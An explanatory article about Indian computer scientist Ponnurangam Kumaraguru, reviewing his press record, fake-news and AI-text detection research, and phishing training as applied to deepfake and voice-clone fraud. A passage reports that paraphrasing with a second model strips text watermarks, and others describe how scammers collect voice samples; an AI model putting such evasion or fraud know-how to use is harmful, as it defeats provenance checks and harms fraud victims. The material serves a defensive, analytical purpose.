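# Ponnurangam Kumaraguru on deepfakes and generative AI harms in India

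## Who Kumaraguru is and what he has said in the media

Ponnurangam Kumaraguru, who goes by "PK", is an Indian computer scientist and a professor at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad (IIIT Hyderabad), where he runs a research group called Precog. For most of his career he has studied online deception and safety, including phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money), rumours on Twitter and WhatsApp, fake followers, and privacy. Since about 2023 he has worked mainly on the safety of AI systems themselves.

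Deepfakes fall between those two interests. India has three broad defences against them: software that detects fakes, training people to recognise them, and legal duties on the platforms that carry them. Kumaraguru has worked on detection and training for more than fifteen years, mostly against older kinds of deception, and has advised the government, which writes the rules for platforms. He has said much less about deepfakes in public than this background might suggest.

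### From phishing to AI safety

In April 2009, Kumaraguru defended his doctoral thesis on protecting people from phishing at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. According to Precog, that work contributed to the creation of Wombat Security Technologies, a company that trained employees to recognise online threats and was sold for 225 million dollars in March 2018. He began teaching at the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology in Delhi (IIIT Delhi) in the summer of 2009 and started Precog there in January 2011. When he gave a talk in August 2019, IIT Kanpur (2019) introduced him as an associate professor in Delhi and an adjunct in Hyderabad. His main post is now in Hyderabad, and he is an adjunct in Delhi. Both institutes are abbreviated as IIIT, which causes some confusion in the press.

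Precog's early projects tended to follow the news. Its members studied fake images that spread on Twitter during Hurricane Sandy, then false posts after the Boston Marathon bombing, and in 2014 they released TweetCred, which scored the credibility of tweets in real time. Several projects produced tools that anyone could install, such as a browser extension that warned of phishing links on Twitter. Outside India, the group is probably best known for its research on "killfies", or deaths while taking selfies.

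Kumaraguru turned to AI safety recently. *Meet Prof. Ponnurangam Kumaraguru “PK”* (Jain, 2022), a profile for IIT Madras from November 2022, still listed his interests as fake news, the judiciary and code-mixed content, meaning text that mixes languages such as Hindi and English. A year later he was giving talks on responsible AI, and in spring 2024 he taught a course on it in Hyderabad. His current lecture on the subject covers three main problems. The first is oversight, where one language model grades another and their similarity can bias the grade. The second is steering, which means adjusting a model's internal representations so that it produces less toxic or biased text. The third is unlearning, which means removing the influence of harmful training data from a model that has already been trained. In February 2025 he briefly explained unlearning and the pitfalls of language models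 for IIIT Hyderabad's blog.

All of this concerns models behaving in ways their developers don't want. Precog's abstract of the lecture doesn't cover the separate problem of a fraudster using a well-behaved video generator to fake a politician's speech. Saying that Kumaraguru works on AI safety therefore does not imply that he works on deepfakes.

Kumaraguru has ties to both government and industry, which affect how one should take his remarks on regulation but don't discredit what he says about platforms or the state. He sat on the Indian government's eight-member committee on non-personal data (roughly, data that does not identify anyone), which Kris Gopalakrishnan chaired. He is a visiting scientist at the Anusandhan National Research Foundation (ANRF), the government's research-funding body. According to Precog, he and his students played "an integral role" in developing a technology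 that many state and central agencies use. The biography that IIT Kanpur circulated in 2019 also lists an advisory role at an unnamed Fortune 500 company.

He also works on constructive uses of synthetic media. With ANRF's support, he leads SARAL AI, an open-source system that turns research papers into videos, podcasts and social media posts in 19 languages. The system does not impersonate anyone, but running it gives him good reason to want rules that distinguish deceptive synthetic video from useful synthetic video.

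His other prominent post is at ACM India, the national branch of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. Its members elected him vice-president in July 2024. Precog's page now introduces him as president, but a January 2026 biography on the same page still lists him as vice-president, so he probably became president during 2026. The office gives him an audience of students and academics but no regulatory power.

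### Deepfakes, cheapfakes and cloned voices

A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording made or altered with AI so that a person seems to do or say something they did not. A cheapfake misleads without generative AI, for example through a trimmed or slowed clip or a false caption on a real photograph. Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to make synthetic speech that sounds like them. Ohio University says criminals need only a few seconds of publicly available audio to clone a voice, which they then use in phone calls to ask for money. Outlook Money's *Trust N.R. Narayana Murthy?* warns Indian investors that a WhatsApp voice note is enough.

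A recent case from Tamil Nadu is typical. On 1 September 2026, the state's Crime Branch registered a case over AI-generated videos that impersonated the chief minister, C. Joseph Vijay, to defraud viewers with promises of financial help. Police had found the videos during routine online surveillance, Mathrubhumi reported. Several seemed to come from Facebook accounts purportedly based in Pakistan, according to ThePrint's *Tamil Nadu Crime Branch-CID registers case over AI deepfake videos* (2026).

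In practice the categories overlap. India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit runs a WhatsApp tipline, a number where the public can send suspect content for checking. In a 2024 article for the World Economic Forum, the unit said it had reviewed hundreds of audio and video files since March of that year and found generative AI in them "in varying degrees". It calls its definitions "evolving". The distinction still matters here because nearly everything Kumaraguru has told journalists about misinformation dates from before 2021 and concerns forwarded text, links and ordinary doctored images.

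### The media record

Searches for Kumaraguru's name in English, Hindi and Tamil found no interview in which he discusses deepfakes. A Telugu outlet may have published one, since he works in a Telugu-speaking city, but he does not appear to have commented on the subject regularly.

He does have a long record of press coverage on related subjects. The table lists the main items, mostly from Precog's two news lists, an older one covering 2011 to February 2024 and the current one. The last column distinguishes items that contain his own words from those that report his group's research.

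| Date | Outlet | Subject | What it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2013 | Doordarshan (state television) | Privacy in India | His words |
| July 2013, January 2014 | Poynter, Wired | Fake images during Hurricane Sandy | Group's research |
| July 2014 | The Times of India | Criminals who exploit breaking news | His words |
| May and July 2015 | Mint | Cyberbullying, online safety | His words |
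| October 2017 | Doordarshan | Selfie deaths | His words |
| July 2018 | Press Trust of India, in many papers | An app to flag false WhatsApp messages | His words |
| August 2018 | Business Standard, Hindi edition | Fake news | His words |
| March to May 2019 | The Times of India, Business Standard, exchange4media, Vikatan (Tamil) | The general election on Twitter | Group's research |
| April 2020 | NDTV, The Times of India, Dainik Jagran and others | The WashKaro health app | Group's research, with a prepared quotation in some reports |
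| February 2022 | The Hindu, Business Standard | The Uttar Pradesh election | Group's research |
| 1 January 2026 | Sansad TV | AI and nation building | His words, on a panel |

Precog lists the BBC, CNN, Reuters and the Washington Post among the outlets that have featured his work. This coverage is about his research and reveals little about his opinions. For example, a 2019 exchange4media article used Precog's data to count hashtags, but it is not a source for his views on what Twitter should do.

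Most of his remarks on misinformation date from the summer of 2018, after mobs had killed people over WhatsApp rumours about child abductors. Business Today's *Soon we'll have an app to highlight fake news on WhatsApp* (2018), from 30 July, mentions an engineer beaten to death by a crowd of about 200 in Karnataka and five men lynched in Maharashtra. Kumaraguru told the Press Trust of India, a news agency, that his team had asked the public to forward suspect messages to a phone number. The team would look for what the messages had in common, perhaps an image, a web address or certain words, and build a model to mark each new message green for legitimate, red for a hoax or yellow if the system could not decide.

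He also offered the rule of thumb that if someone has forwarded a message, "it is a high probability that it is a fake message". This is much too broad as a test for individual messages, since people also forward greetings, jokes and recipes. It makes more sense as one signal among several, which is how he described the model in an undated interview that Achiverai's *How a Delhi-based professor is fixing WhatsApp’s fake news problem* reposts without naming the original outlet. He said the model would learn which features were strong and which weak, and gave links and negative sentiment as examples. An app that inspects WhatsApp messages could undo the encryption that lets only sender and recipient read them, but he said his would run entirely on the phone: "We are not sending any data to our servers."

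The 2018 stories are largely one conversation that several newsrooms printed, so they should not be counted as separate interviews. Deccan Chronicle's *This app can flag fake news on WhatsApp* and The Asian Age's *Experts develop app to fight fake news* share whole sentences.

The closest thing to a claim about deepfakes in his press record is in the Achiverai text from the same coverage, which describes the planned system, in the reporter's words, as able to identify fake video and audio as well as text and images. The app the group released in February 2019, WhatsFarzi (*farzi* is Hindi for "fake"), could not check video. *College students develop an app to fight fake news* (2019), a newspaper article that survives in a blogger's copy, explains that users had to paste a text or image into the app, which then rated it on a coloured scale. This is a weaker safeguard than the automatic labels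 he had described, because users have to doubt a message before they check it. In the same article, Kumaraguru, the project's principal investigator, modestly described the app as "a tool to check the authenticity of content circulated on WhatsApp". In CollegeDekho's *IIIT Delhi Students Develop App to Detect Fake News*, he traces the idea to a browser extension for Facebook and Twitter that one of his doctoral students built in 2015.

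His fullest comments are in *Fake News plagues India's WhatsApp users*, an article by the journalist Pia Heikkilä for a European magazine on adult education. The article is undated, but he was still an associate professor, a title he held until November 2019, and the WhatsApp hotline was already running, so the interview dates from 2018 or 2019. He played down the novelty of rumours, saying that "people have always loved to gossip" and that only the platforms had changed. He said some people spread falsehoods for money or web traffic, some did so out of malice or boredom, and others were "simply well-meaning relatives or friends". He blamed India's difficulty partly on how quickly phones and data had become cheap, within about five years, which left people no time to get used to the information that came with them.

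Kumaraguru's proposal to Heikkilä combines two of the defences that writers on deepfakes usually treat separately. Software would first judge a message, and over time its users would learn the reasons behind its verdicts and apply them without help, on WhatsApp and elsewhere. The idea is attractive for the rumours of 2018, where a person can see the reasons, such as a dubious link or alarmist wording. It applies less easily to a good deepfake, because a detector may pick up statistical traces that no viewer could perceive, leaving the viewer little to learn from it. Kumaraguru did not address that case, and few people would have expected him to in 2018.

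Coverage peaked again in April 2020 with WashKaro, a phone app that he developed with Tavpritesh Sethi, a clinician and data scientist at IIIT Delhi. It offered Covid-19 health information as Hindi audio, Bluetooth-based distancing alerts, a symptom tracker and, later, a chatbot. Sethi said it was meant to stop false information that travelled faster than the disease. Kumaraguru contributed a prepared statement, which BioSpectrum India printed, saying that he had worked on misinformation "for a while now" and that his broad research theme was "Saving Lives". Because the app tried to displace bad information by supplying good information, we can learn something from it about his range but very little about his view of fabricated media.

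Kumaraguru himself is rarely quoted in the press after 2020. Precog's entries for the 2022 Uttar Pradesh election concern the group's analysis, and its list from March 2024 onwards consists mostly of papers, theses and campus talks. Deepfakes became a political issue in India during this period, and the Deepfakes Analysis Unit opened its tipline weeks before the 2024 general election. Kumaraguru spoke to thousands of students in those years, often in long question-and-answer sessions on responsible AI or generative AI. Deepfakes may well have come up, but Precog's notices only outline the topics.

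The exception is Sansad TV, the Indian parliament's channel, which scheduled a panel discussion with him for 7:30 pm on 1 January 2026. It ran for a little over half an hour. Its Hindi title, about a young country using AI to build the nation, suggests a programme about opportunity. Precog's notice doesn't describe what he said, so the broadcast is evidence that the channel regards him as an authority on AI, but not of any position on deepfakes.

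## What software can detect, and where it fails

Kumaraguru has told journalists little about what detection software cannot do. He came closest in 2018, with the yellow label his team's app gave to WhatsApp messages it could not classify. He goes further in his papers. In the most recent one on the subject, a 2024 study of AI-written Hindi, he and five co-authors conclude that current detectors are fragile and that methods that work in English often fail in Hindi. His group's best detection scores came mostly from clues that modern deepfakes may not leave.

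### Judging the post instead of the picture

When Hurricane Sandy hit the eastern United States in October 2012, Twitter users shared fake photographs of sharks in flooded streets. In *Faking Sandy*, Gupta, Lamba and colleagues, including Kumaraguru, tried to separate tweets with fake photographs from tweets with real ones. They started from 1.8 million tweets about the storm and used press reports, chiefly a list in The Guardian, to establish which images were fake. They identified eight fake images, which appeared in 10,350 tweets, and found 5,767 tweets with real images.

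Their classifier used facts about the account, such as its age and number of followers, and about the tweet, such as its length, question marks and emotional words. It did not analyze the photographs, because they thought that would be too slow and costly. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a chain of simple tests, was right 97.65% of the time with the tweet features but only 53.24% with the account features. Guessing would have been right about half the time, since they had balanced the two classes.

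The higher figure shows that the classifier could recognise eight known hoaxes, but gives little indication of how it would have handled a new one. About 86% of the tweets with fake images were retweets, and the authors acknowledge that the resulting similarity between tweets may explain the accuracy. They trained the classifier on nine tenths of the tweets and tested it on the rest, in rotation, but they describe no step that kept copies of a tweet together. The training data therefore probably included copies of many of the test tweets.

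The findings on how the pictures spread are more reliable. Thirty accounts drew 90% of the retweets. Only 11% of the retweet links were between an account and one of its followers, so most people seem to have found the pictures through search or trending topics.

*TweetCred* (Gupta, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2014) turned this approach into a browser extension that showed a score from 1 to 7 beside every tweet. It scored each tweet on its own, using 45 features such as the number of characters, the number of retweets and the reputation of any linked website. Crowd workers in the United States labelled about 500 tweets from each of six crises in 2013, including the Boston Marathon bombing and Cyclone Phailin in India. A ranking algorithm learned from these labels how to order tweets.

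The labels recorded whether a worker would believe a tweet, and nobody checked whether it was true. By that standard, a convincing deepfake deserves a high score. The training scale also gave three points out of five to a tweet that had information about the crisis but wasn't believable, two to a related tweet without information, and one to an unrelated tweet. This may suit an emergency office scanning for news of a flood, but it makes little sense on an ordinary timeline.

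Over three months, TweetCred scored about 5.4 million tweets for 1,127 users, usually within six seconds. Users commented on 1,273 scores and disputed about 60% of them, mostly as too low. Gupta and colleagues point out that people are more likely to respond to a score that annoys them, so overall disagreement was probably lower. One user complained that trusted contacts got poor ratings, and another could not tell what a middling score meant for a joke or an opinion. Patrick Meier, a co-author, had told readers of his blog iRevolutions that the tool was for disaster tweets and not for "any random topic on Twitter".

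### SpotFake, step by step

SpotFake was an advance because it used the image as well as the words. It also detects fake news without having to learn a second task at the same time, such as telling one news event from another. Singhal (2023), in *Identify, Inspect and Intervene Multimodal Fake News*, a doctoral thesis that Kumaraguru co-supervised, explains that earlier systems of this kind needed such a task and lost about 10% of their performance on average without it.

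One of the thesis's examples is a Sandy photograph into which somebody had spliced sharks, with a caption about "the presence of sharks during Hurricane Sandy 2012". In the version for Twitter, SpotFake would process the post as follows:

1. The software splits the caption into words or parts of words and fixes its length at 23 pieces, enough for 95% of the posts. This caption is shorter, so zeros fill the empty places.

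2. BERT, a language model that learned from Wikipedia and a collection of books, converts the caption into 768 numbers that represent its meaning in context. Two further layers reduce these to 32.

3. The software resizes the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels. VGG-19, a network that learned to recognise objects in ordinary photographs, converts it into 4,096 numbers. Two layers reduce these to 2,742 and then to 32.

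4. The software joins the two sets of 32 numbers, passes them through a layer of 64 units, and a final layer labels the post real or fake.

No step checks the image for signs of editing, such as the edge of a pasted shark. The thesis lists both BERT and VGG-19 as frozen during training, so only the small layers on top learn anything about fake news. Those layers can learn that a picture of sharks in a street, with this sort of caption, is usually a hoax. A faked but plausible scene, such as a minister at a desk, gives them much less evidence to use.

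Singhal tested SpotFake on about 17,000 tweets and about 9,500 posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, after removing posts whose images were missing. It correctly classified 77.8% of the Twitter test posts and 89.2% of the Weibo ones, about 3 and 6.5 percentage points more than the best earlier systems. On Twitter it caught 90% of the fakes but also labelled 39% of the real posts fake. If 50 of every 1,000 posts were fake, SpotFake would catch 45 of them at those rates and wrongly flag about 374 real posts, so only about one flag in nine would be correct.

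The 89.2% accuracy on Weibo is also less impressive than it appears. It fits the separate figures for fake and real posts only if about 77% of the test posts were fake, although the full dataset is almost evenly divided. A program that labelled every post fake would score 77% on such a test.

A successor, SpotFake+, handles full-length articles. It scored 84.6% on political stories, against 74% for a similar model that used text alone, but on celebrity stories adding pictures raised the score by only two points. In the abstract of the thesis, Singhal argues that published scores across the field are probably much too high, because models may exploit accidental patterns in the datasets, and calls using several media to detect fake news "far from solved".

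### AI-written Hindi

In its 2024 study, the group moved from asking whether a story is false to asking whether a machine wrote it. These are different questions, because an AI-written article can be accurate and a person can write a hoax. Machine-written text is not a deepfake in the sense used here, though it can serve as the script for one.

In *Counter Turing Test (CT^2)*, Kavathekar, Rani and colleagues (2024) asked 26 language models to write articles from Hindi headlines. They rejected 21 of the models, mostly for producing nothing, gibberish or text that drifted into English. The other five wrote about 29,600 articles. The researchers tested five detectors on these and on 7,043 human-written articles from BBC Hindi and NDTV, an Indian broadcaster. The table shows the share of AI-written articles that four of the detectors caught when the headlines came from NDTV.

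| Detector | What it relies on | GPT-4 | Bard | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | Training against a program that paraphrases to escape detection | 0.9% | 9.2% | 38.2% |
| ConDA | Features that different text generators share | 35.8% | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| RAIDAR | How little a language model changes the text when it rewrites it | 74.6% | 91.0% | 94.2% |
| J-Guard | Departures from journalistic style, such as odd punctuation or date formats | 99.2% | 99.0% | 99.9% |

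J-Guard looks effective on the news source it was trained on, but its performance fell by 10 to 27% when it was trained on BBC articles and tested on NDTV ones. Both sources are professional newsrooms that publish in Hindi, so this is a small change compared with moving from news articles to WhatsApp forwards.

The fifth detector shows why English methods can go wrong in Hindi. It estimates a text's "intrinsic dimension", roughly the number of independent directions in which its word representations vary, and assumes that human writing scores higher than machine writing. Human text in most European languages scores about 9. The human-written Hindi articles scored just under 7, and so did GPT-4's. A cut-off suited to English could therefore label ordinary Hindi journalism as machine-made, and no cut-off would separate it from GPT-4's articles.

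The paper also ranks the 26 models by how hard their Hindi is to detect, and describes the top group, which includes Gemma, as nearly undetectable. This seems inconsistent with the paper's own results, in which RAIDAR and J-Guard caught almost all of Gemma's articles, so the detector scores are a better guide to detectability than the ranking.

By October 2026 Hindi had a much larger test. In *TRIDENT and SHAKTI*, Agrahari, Kumar and Singh (2026) assembled about a million samples of news, essays, encyclopedia entries and answers to questions, with text from eight families of models, including one built for Indian languages. Their detector, TRIDENT, uses a language model to translate a Hindi passage into English and back, then measures how much the meaning has changed. Human text tends to change more than machine-written text, which often comes back almost the same because it is already in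 the style that the translating model tends to produce.

TRIDENT was right 84 to 90% of the time, depending on the type of text, and 82 to 87% of the time on text from a generator left out of its training data. On misspelled text, its best version fell to 52%, which is close to chance. J-Guard scored 80% when Agrahari and colleagues ran it on the 2024 dataset, compared with 98 to 99% in the original paper. The two teams probably trained it differently, since the earlier scores cover one generator and one news source at a time.

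Real Indian messages are full of misspellings, and many mix Hindi with English. The 2024 study excluded output that switched languages, and the 2026 benchmark has no category for private messages. These scores are therefore a poor guide to how well detectors work on code-mixed text, which Kumaraguru's group has studied for years. A smaller dataset, IndicDetect, covers Telugu and Tamil as well as Hindi.

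### Watermarks

A watermark avoids some of this guesswork because the generator leaves a signal. In the text method that Kavathekar and colleagues tested, the model slightly favours certain words, and software later counts them to see whether there are more than chance would produce. They had Gemma-2B paraphrase watermarked text from the larger Gemma-7B. Afterwards the watermark was statistically undetectable, even in samples where half the units of text had carried it.

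Anyone with a second language model can do the same. The experiment concerns text, so it doesn't show how easily someone could remove a watermark from the pixels of a video or the sound of a voice recording. In any medium, a missing watermark doesn't prove that content is authentic, because watermarks can identify output only from companies that add them, and a fraudster can choose a generator that doesn't.

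### Whole scenes and cloned voices

Precog's news list from March 2024 to August 2026 includes the Hindi paper and another system that combines text with images, but nothing on detecting deepfake video or cloned voices. The older results don't make up for this. The spliced photographs of Hurricane Sandy had originals, so a journalist who found one could show what somebody had added. A current generator can make the street, the water and the sharks together, so there is no original to find. A cloned voice on a phone call has no caption, retweet count or author profile to analyze.

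The same change affects detectors that do examine the media. Shaastra's *Tech tools fight deepfakes* describes face-swapping tools such as Deepswap and FaceMagic, which replace one part of an existing video. A detector can focus on the face, which may not match its surroundings. A fully synthetic scene may have no such mismatch, and if no face is visible, a detector that focuses on faces has nothing to examine. Full-frame detectors therefore analyse the entire picture, including the background and changes between frames. In principle, they can catch a wider range of fakes, but they still learn from the output of known generators, and a new generator may leave different traces.

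Looking closely at an image is not a dependable substitute for software. Shaastra's *Believe it or not* describes Kundu, a doctoral student at the University of California, Riverside, who had built a model to improve deepfake detection. He spent a day wondering how a childhood friend had met Lionel Messi before realising that the photograph was AI-generated.

Fake audio can be hard to detect because phone networks and messaging apps compress speech, and traffic or music can cover the faint irregularities that a detector needs. Detection can still work on a forwarded clip. Factly, a fact-checking organisation in Hyderabad, ran a three-minute cryptocurrency advertisement through several AI tools and found that the voices were fabricated, according to a Mint article on Magzter. Its founder, Rakesh Dubbudu, also looks for odd body language and added sound. One success doesn't establish an error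 rate or show that the same tools would work on a ten-second call from a busy street.

The Indian government is funding more specialised work. IANS's *Govt strengthens rules to curb AI deepfakes* (2026) reported that it had approved 13 responsible-AI projects for deepfake detection by July 2026. They include Saakshya, a system of cooperating AI agents from IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras, and a real-time detector of fake voices from IIT Kharagpur. The funding decisions are not evidence that the tools work.

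### One detector or several

A universal detector would be most useful to fact-checkers, who receive a clip without knowing which program made it or whether to suspect the face, the voice or the whole scene. In Hindi, J-Guard loses accuracy between two newsrooms, so a single detector for every medium and language looks a long way off. TRIDENT is general in a more limited way. The same method's accuracy ranged from 77% in Russian to 91% in Arabic, but Agrahari and colleagues had to set a separate cut-off for each language. At the Hindi cut-off of 0.875, the detector would label as human much of the Russian machine-written text that it catches at 0.689.

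A detector built for one setting can use features of that setting. For live calls, Chinmay Hegde's team at NYU developed eight visual and 22 audio challenges, such as making a hand gesture or whispering, that are easy for a person but hard for a real-time deepfake to imitate. A bank that checks a customer's identity over a video call could use these challenges because it controls the conversation, but they can't be used on a forwarded video.

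In June 2026 India's Home Ministry warned that deepfakes might defeat facial recognition, "liveness" checks (tests that a real person is in front of the camera) and banks' video identity checks. According to IANS's *AI deepfakes emerging as new threat to financial systems, warns Centre* (2026), fraudsters collect material for these deepfakes by persuading victims to perform particular facial actions on deceptive calls. If a bank always requested the same movements, fraudsters would know what to record, so it would do better to vary its requests unpredictably.

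The evidence so far favors the narrow detectors, as long as their users know where each one fails. For forwarded clips, that means running several detectors and having a person weigh the results, as Factly did. This takes time, and the cryptocurrency video had already spread through WhatsApp groups across the country before it reached Factly's newsroom.

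## Teaching people to recognise scams and cloned voices

A person who answers a phone call usually has to decide alone whether it is a scam, because there is no time for a newsroom to analyse it. Kumaraguru doesn't appear to have advised the public on cloned voices, but his doctoral thesis, *PhishGuru* (Kumaraguru, 2009), describes an older kind of phone fraud. Criminals dialled numbers at random, told people that someone had misused their credit card, and gave them a number to call. The number led to a copy of the bank's voice menu, which asked for the card number and PIN.

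He advised people to phone the company on a number from a reliable source. He admitted that nobody in his early studies had done so, but he kept the tip because it reminded people that they could reach a company offline.

The rest of his training concerned email and websites. He hoped its design principles would help in "other risky online situations", and suggested trying them next on links in instant messages and on email attachments. Applying his results to cloned voices is therefore an inference that he does not make in the thesis.

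### PhishGuru and Anti-Phishing Phil

PhishGuru sends people fake phishing emails. Only those who click on the link get a lesson, a one-page comic strip that appears in place of the website they expected. In it, a fish called PhishGuru explains how the fraud works and what to do next time, such as typing a web address into the browser instead of trusting a link.

The timing of the lesson matters. In a pilot test, people who saw it only after trying to log in didn't understand why they were being warned about links. The format seems to matter too. In a laboratory study with three groups of ten, nine of the people who had received ordinary security notices fell for the final phishing email, compared with seven who had seen a page of text and pictures and three who had seen the comic.

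Anti-Phishing Phil, a game that Kumaraguru developed with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, teaches people to read web addresses. The player controls a young fish that has to eat worms carrying genuine addresses and reject worms carrying fraudulent ones. The player loses ten seconds for rejecting a genuine address and one of three lives for eating a fraudulent one.

The team wanted to know whether training made people better at telling fraudulent websites from genuine ones or just more suspicious. After 14 people spent 15 minutes reading existing advice from eBay, Microsoft and others, the share of fraudulent websites they accepted fell from 38% to 12%, but the share of genuine websites they rejected rose from 3% to 41%.

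Signal detection theory separates these effects. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well a person tells fraudulent sites from genuine ones, and the criterion measures how readily they call a site fraudulent. The existing advice changed the criterion without significantly improving sensitivity. In an online trial of the game, sensitivity rose from 1.49 to 2.46 and was 2.47 a week later. However, only 674 of the 2,021 people who finished the game took the last test, and they had scored better than the others straight after playing.

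### The campus trial

The main field experiment on PhishGuru began in November 2008. Kumaraguru and his colleagues invited 21,351 students and staff at Carnegie Mellon to take part, and 515 volunteered. Over 28 days, each volunteer received three genuine emails from the university's security office and seven simulated phishing emails, which imitated university messages such as a password alert.

The researchers randomly divided the volunteers into three groups. One received no training, the second could see a lesson by clicking on the first day, and the third had another chance on day 14. The table covers everyone in each group, including people who never clicked and so never saw a lesson.

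| Group | People | Clicked on day 0 | Clicked on day 28 | Gave login details on day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 172 | 52.3% | 44.2% | 30.8% |
| One chance of a lesson | 172 | 51.7% | 23.8% | 17.4% |
| Two chances | 171 | 45.0% | 25.6% | 17.5% |

Among volunteers who had clicked on the first day, 54.4% of the untrained group clicked again on day 28, compared with 27.0% of those given one lesson. Training didn't significantly reduce responses to the genuine emails, so the trained volunteers had not just become wary of all email. Volunteers aged 18 to 25 were the most likely to click, both before training and four weeks later.

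The evidence for a second lesson is weaker. Kumaraguru reports that 14.7% of people who had two lessons gave their details on day 28, against 31.4% of comparable people who had one. Those percentages are consistent with 5 of 34 people and 11 of 35, a difference that would not be statistically significant by the usual test. The table shows almost no difference between the full groups.

### The hospital trial

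In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller benefit from training at UC San Diego Health, a large Californian healthcare provider. They analysed eight months of simulated phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees in 2023. The organisation had randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked.

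On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting an Outlook password, while almost 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. How recently employees had completed their compulsory annual security course made no significant difference.

More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were later about 19% less likely to click than those who received one but didn't finish it. Ho and colleagues warn that the difference may partly reflect the sort of person who finishes a lesson.

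They suggest that earlier studies reported better results because volunteers in a laboratory pay attention. They mistakenly count the Carnegie Mellon trial as a laboratory study, but it used people's real inboxes and an untrained control group. Their point about attention may still apply, because the campus volunteers had signed up for a study on identity theft, whereas the hospital staff received the emails as part of their jobs.

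Other differences make the two results hard to compare. About half of the campus volunteers in the training groups clicked on the first day and saw the comic. At the hospital, fewer than 10% of staff clicked in the first month, so most of the "trained" employees had received no lesson by then. The hospital's error page may also have alerted some of the control group, while untrained volunteers on campus saw a convincing login page and a thank-you message. The hospital recorded only clicks, while the campus trial also recorded whether people entered their login details. This can't account for the gap, since clicks alone fell by almost half on campus.

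The hospital trial is the better guide for an employer considering buying a training programme. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, set out to reproduce earlier negative results and also found such training ineffective. The campus trial is still good evidence that people who read a short, clear lesson can use it a month later. For phone fraud, this is a reason to teach one simple rule rather than a long list of warning signs.

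### A nephew's voice

A woman in Hyderabad lost about 140,000 rupees to a caller who sounded like her nephew and spoke Punjabi the way her family does. Phishing lessons would have helped her at only some points in the fraud.

Scammers can collect a voice sample before the victim knows anything about it. In another Indian case, a businessman nearly sent money for his son's supposed medical bills in London, although the son was in Bengaluru. A police officer told Outlook Money that the fraudster had taken less than a minute of the son's voice from an Instagram reel. An expert quoted by NDTV says people can't prevent scammers from getting a sample, because scammers can also record them through a "wrong number" call. The anti-phishing advice not to give out personal information is little help when a few ordinary sentences are enough to clone a voice.

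A trained person can inspect the address behind a link before clicking, and players of Anti-Phishing Phil became faster and more accurate at this. Someone listening to a voice on the phone has nothing similar to inspect. The closest thing is the caller's number, but a scammer can explain an unfamiliar number by claiming to be a nephew who has lost his phone. In the Hyderabad case, the family's own Punjabi probably made the call more convincing, but it proved only that the caller or the caller's software could produce it.

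The story adds time pressure. Moneylife's *Fraud Alert* describes a similar call to a woman in Mumbai. A copy of her nephew's voice said he had been arrested after an accident and needed Rs 1 lakh for bail immediately. Kumaraguru's thesis cites psychological research showing that people under stress tend to take the first solution that seems to work, and the caller offers one, which is to send the money. Phishing lessons commonly teach urgency as a warning sign, but it is less useful here because a nephew who really had been arrested would also need help quickly.

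PhishGuru teaches people never to give out personal information in response to an emailed request, however genuine the email looks. This is the lesson that carries over best to cloned voices, where the equivalent would be never to send money because of an incoming call, however familiar the voice. The Hyderabad woman could have followed that rule without deciding whether the voice was real.

PhishGuru's method of delivery is harder to copy. It teaches people a lesson right after they make a harmless mistake, but a simulated call from a relative in trouble could cause real distress. Kumaraguru thought that companies could send fake phishing emails to their staff but not to their customers. Families could rehearse such a call if everyone agreed beforehand, but then the call would no longer be a surprise.

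A victim who has already paid needs to report the fraud quickly. In an AI fraud case in Kerala, police found that the money had gone to an account in Gujarat and then to four more in Maharashtra, according to Newschecker.

### Official warnings and private surveys

In a June 2026 advisory on faked faces in bank identity checks, the Home Ministry advised people to lock their biometric profiles and report suspicious activity to the National Cyber Crime Reporting Portal, according to IANS's *AI Deepfakes Threaten Financial Systems* (2026). The ministry also urged banks and payment companies to strengthen their customer checks immediately, according to The New Indian Express' *MHA warns against rising AI deepfake fraud targeting banks, fintechs* (2026).

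This is sensible advice against identity theft, and the reporting portal is useful to any victim. But locking her biometric profile would not have protected the Hyderabad woman, because the caller persuaded her to make the payment herself and did not need to impersonate her to the bank.

Deccan Chronicle's *Deepfake Ads of PM, CMS Used To Dupe Public* (October 2026) described a different fraud. Facebook and Instagram advertisements used deepfakes of the prime minister and chief ministers to promote fake welfare schemes, and victims lost money through UPI, India's instant payment system. Kumaraguru's old advice works well here because anyone can look up a welfare scheme on a government website without going through the advertisement.

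Figures on the prevalence of voice cloning often come from companies with something to sell. Swarajya (2023) called Indians the worst hit in the world, drawing on research by McAfee, which sells security software. Ohio University reports that 28% of people surveyed by Starling Bank, a British bank, said an AI voice-cloning scam had targeted them in the past year. People can't always tell whether a voice was cloned, so the true share could be higher or lower.

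### Checking the caller

People can sometimes detect a deepfake by noticing flaws. Moneylife reports that an accountant in Bengaluru was about to pay a supplier on his boss's orders when he noticed that the lips on the video call didn't quite match the words. He checked with his real boss and discovered the fraud, but a voice call would not have given him that clue.

Audio flaws are also disappearing. The Tech Panda cites a December 2025 report in Fortune that listeners can no longer reliably tell cloned voices from real ones. Some people may pay even when they notice a flaw. In the Starling survey, 8% said they would probably send whatever a loved one asked for, even if the call seemed strange. Flaws are still a good reason to check a call, but not hearing any doesn't make it safe to pay.

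Teaching people to distrust voices when they can't tell real ones from cloned ones would probably make them more suspicious without making them more accurate, as the old phishing advice did. That could be dangerous when the voice is a relative's. NDTV warns that people may come to doubt real distress calls and spend time verifying them when they should be helping.

Calling back is better because it brings in new information. The woman in Hyderabad could have hung up and rung her nephew on the number she already had for him, or asked another relative where he was. Calling back only works if the number doesn't come from the caller. When Kumaraguru's team spoke to six older people in Pittsburgh, most didn't know that it could be dangerous to call a number given in a phishing message.

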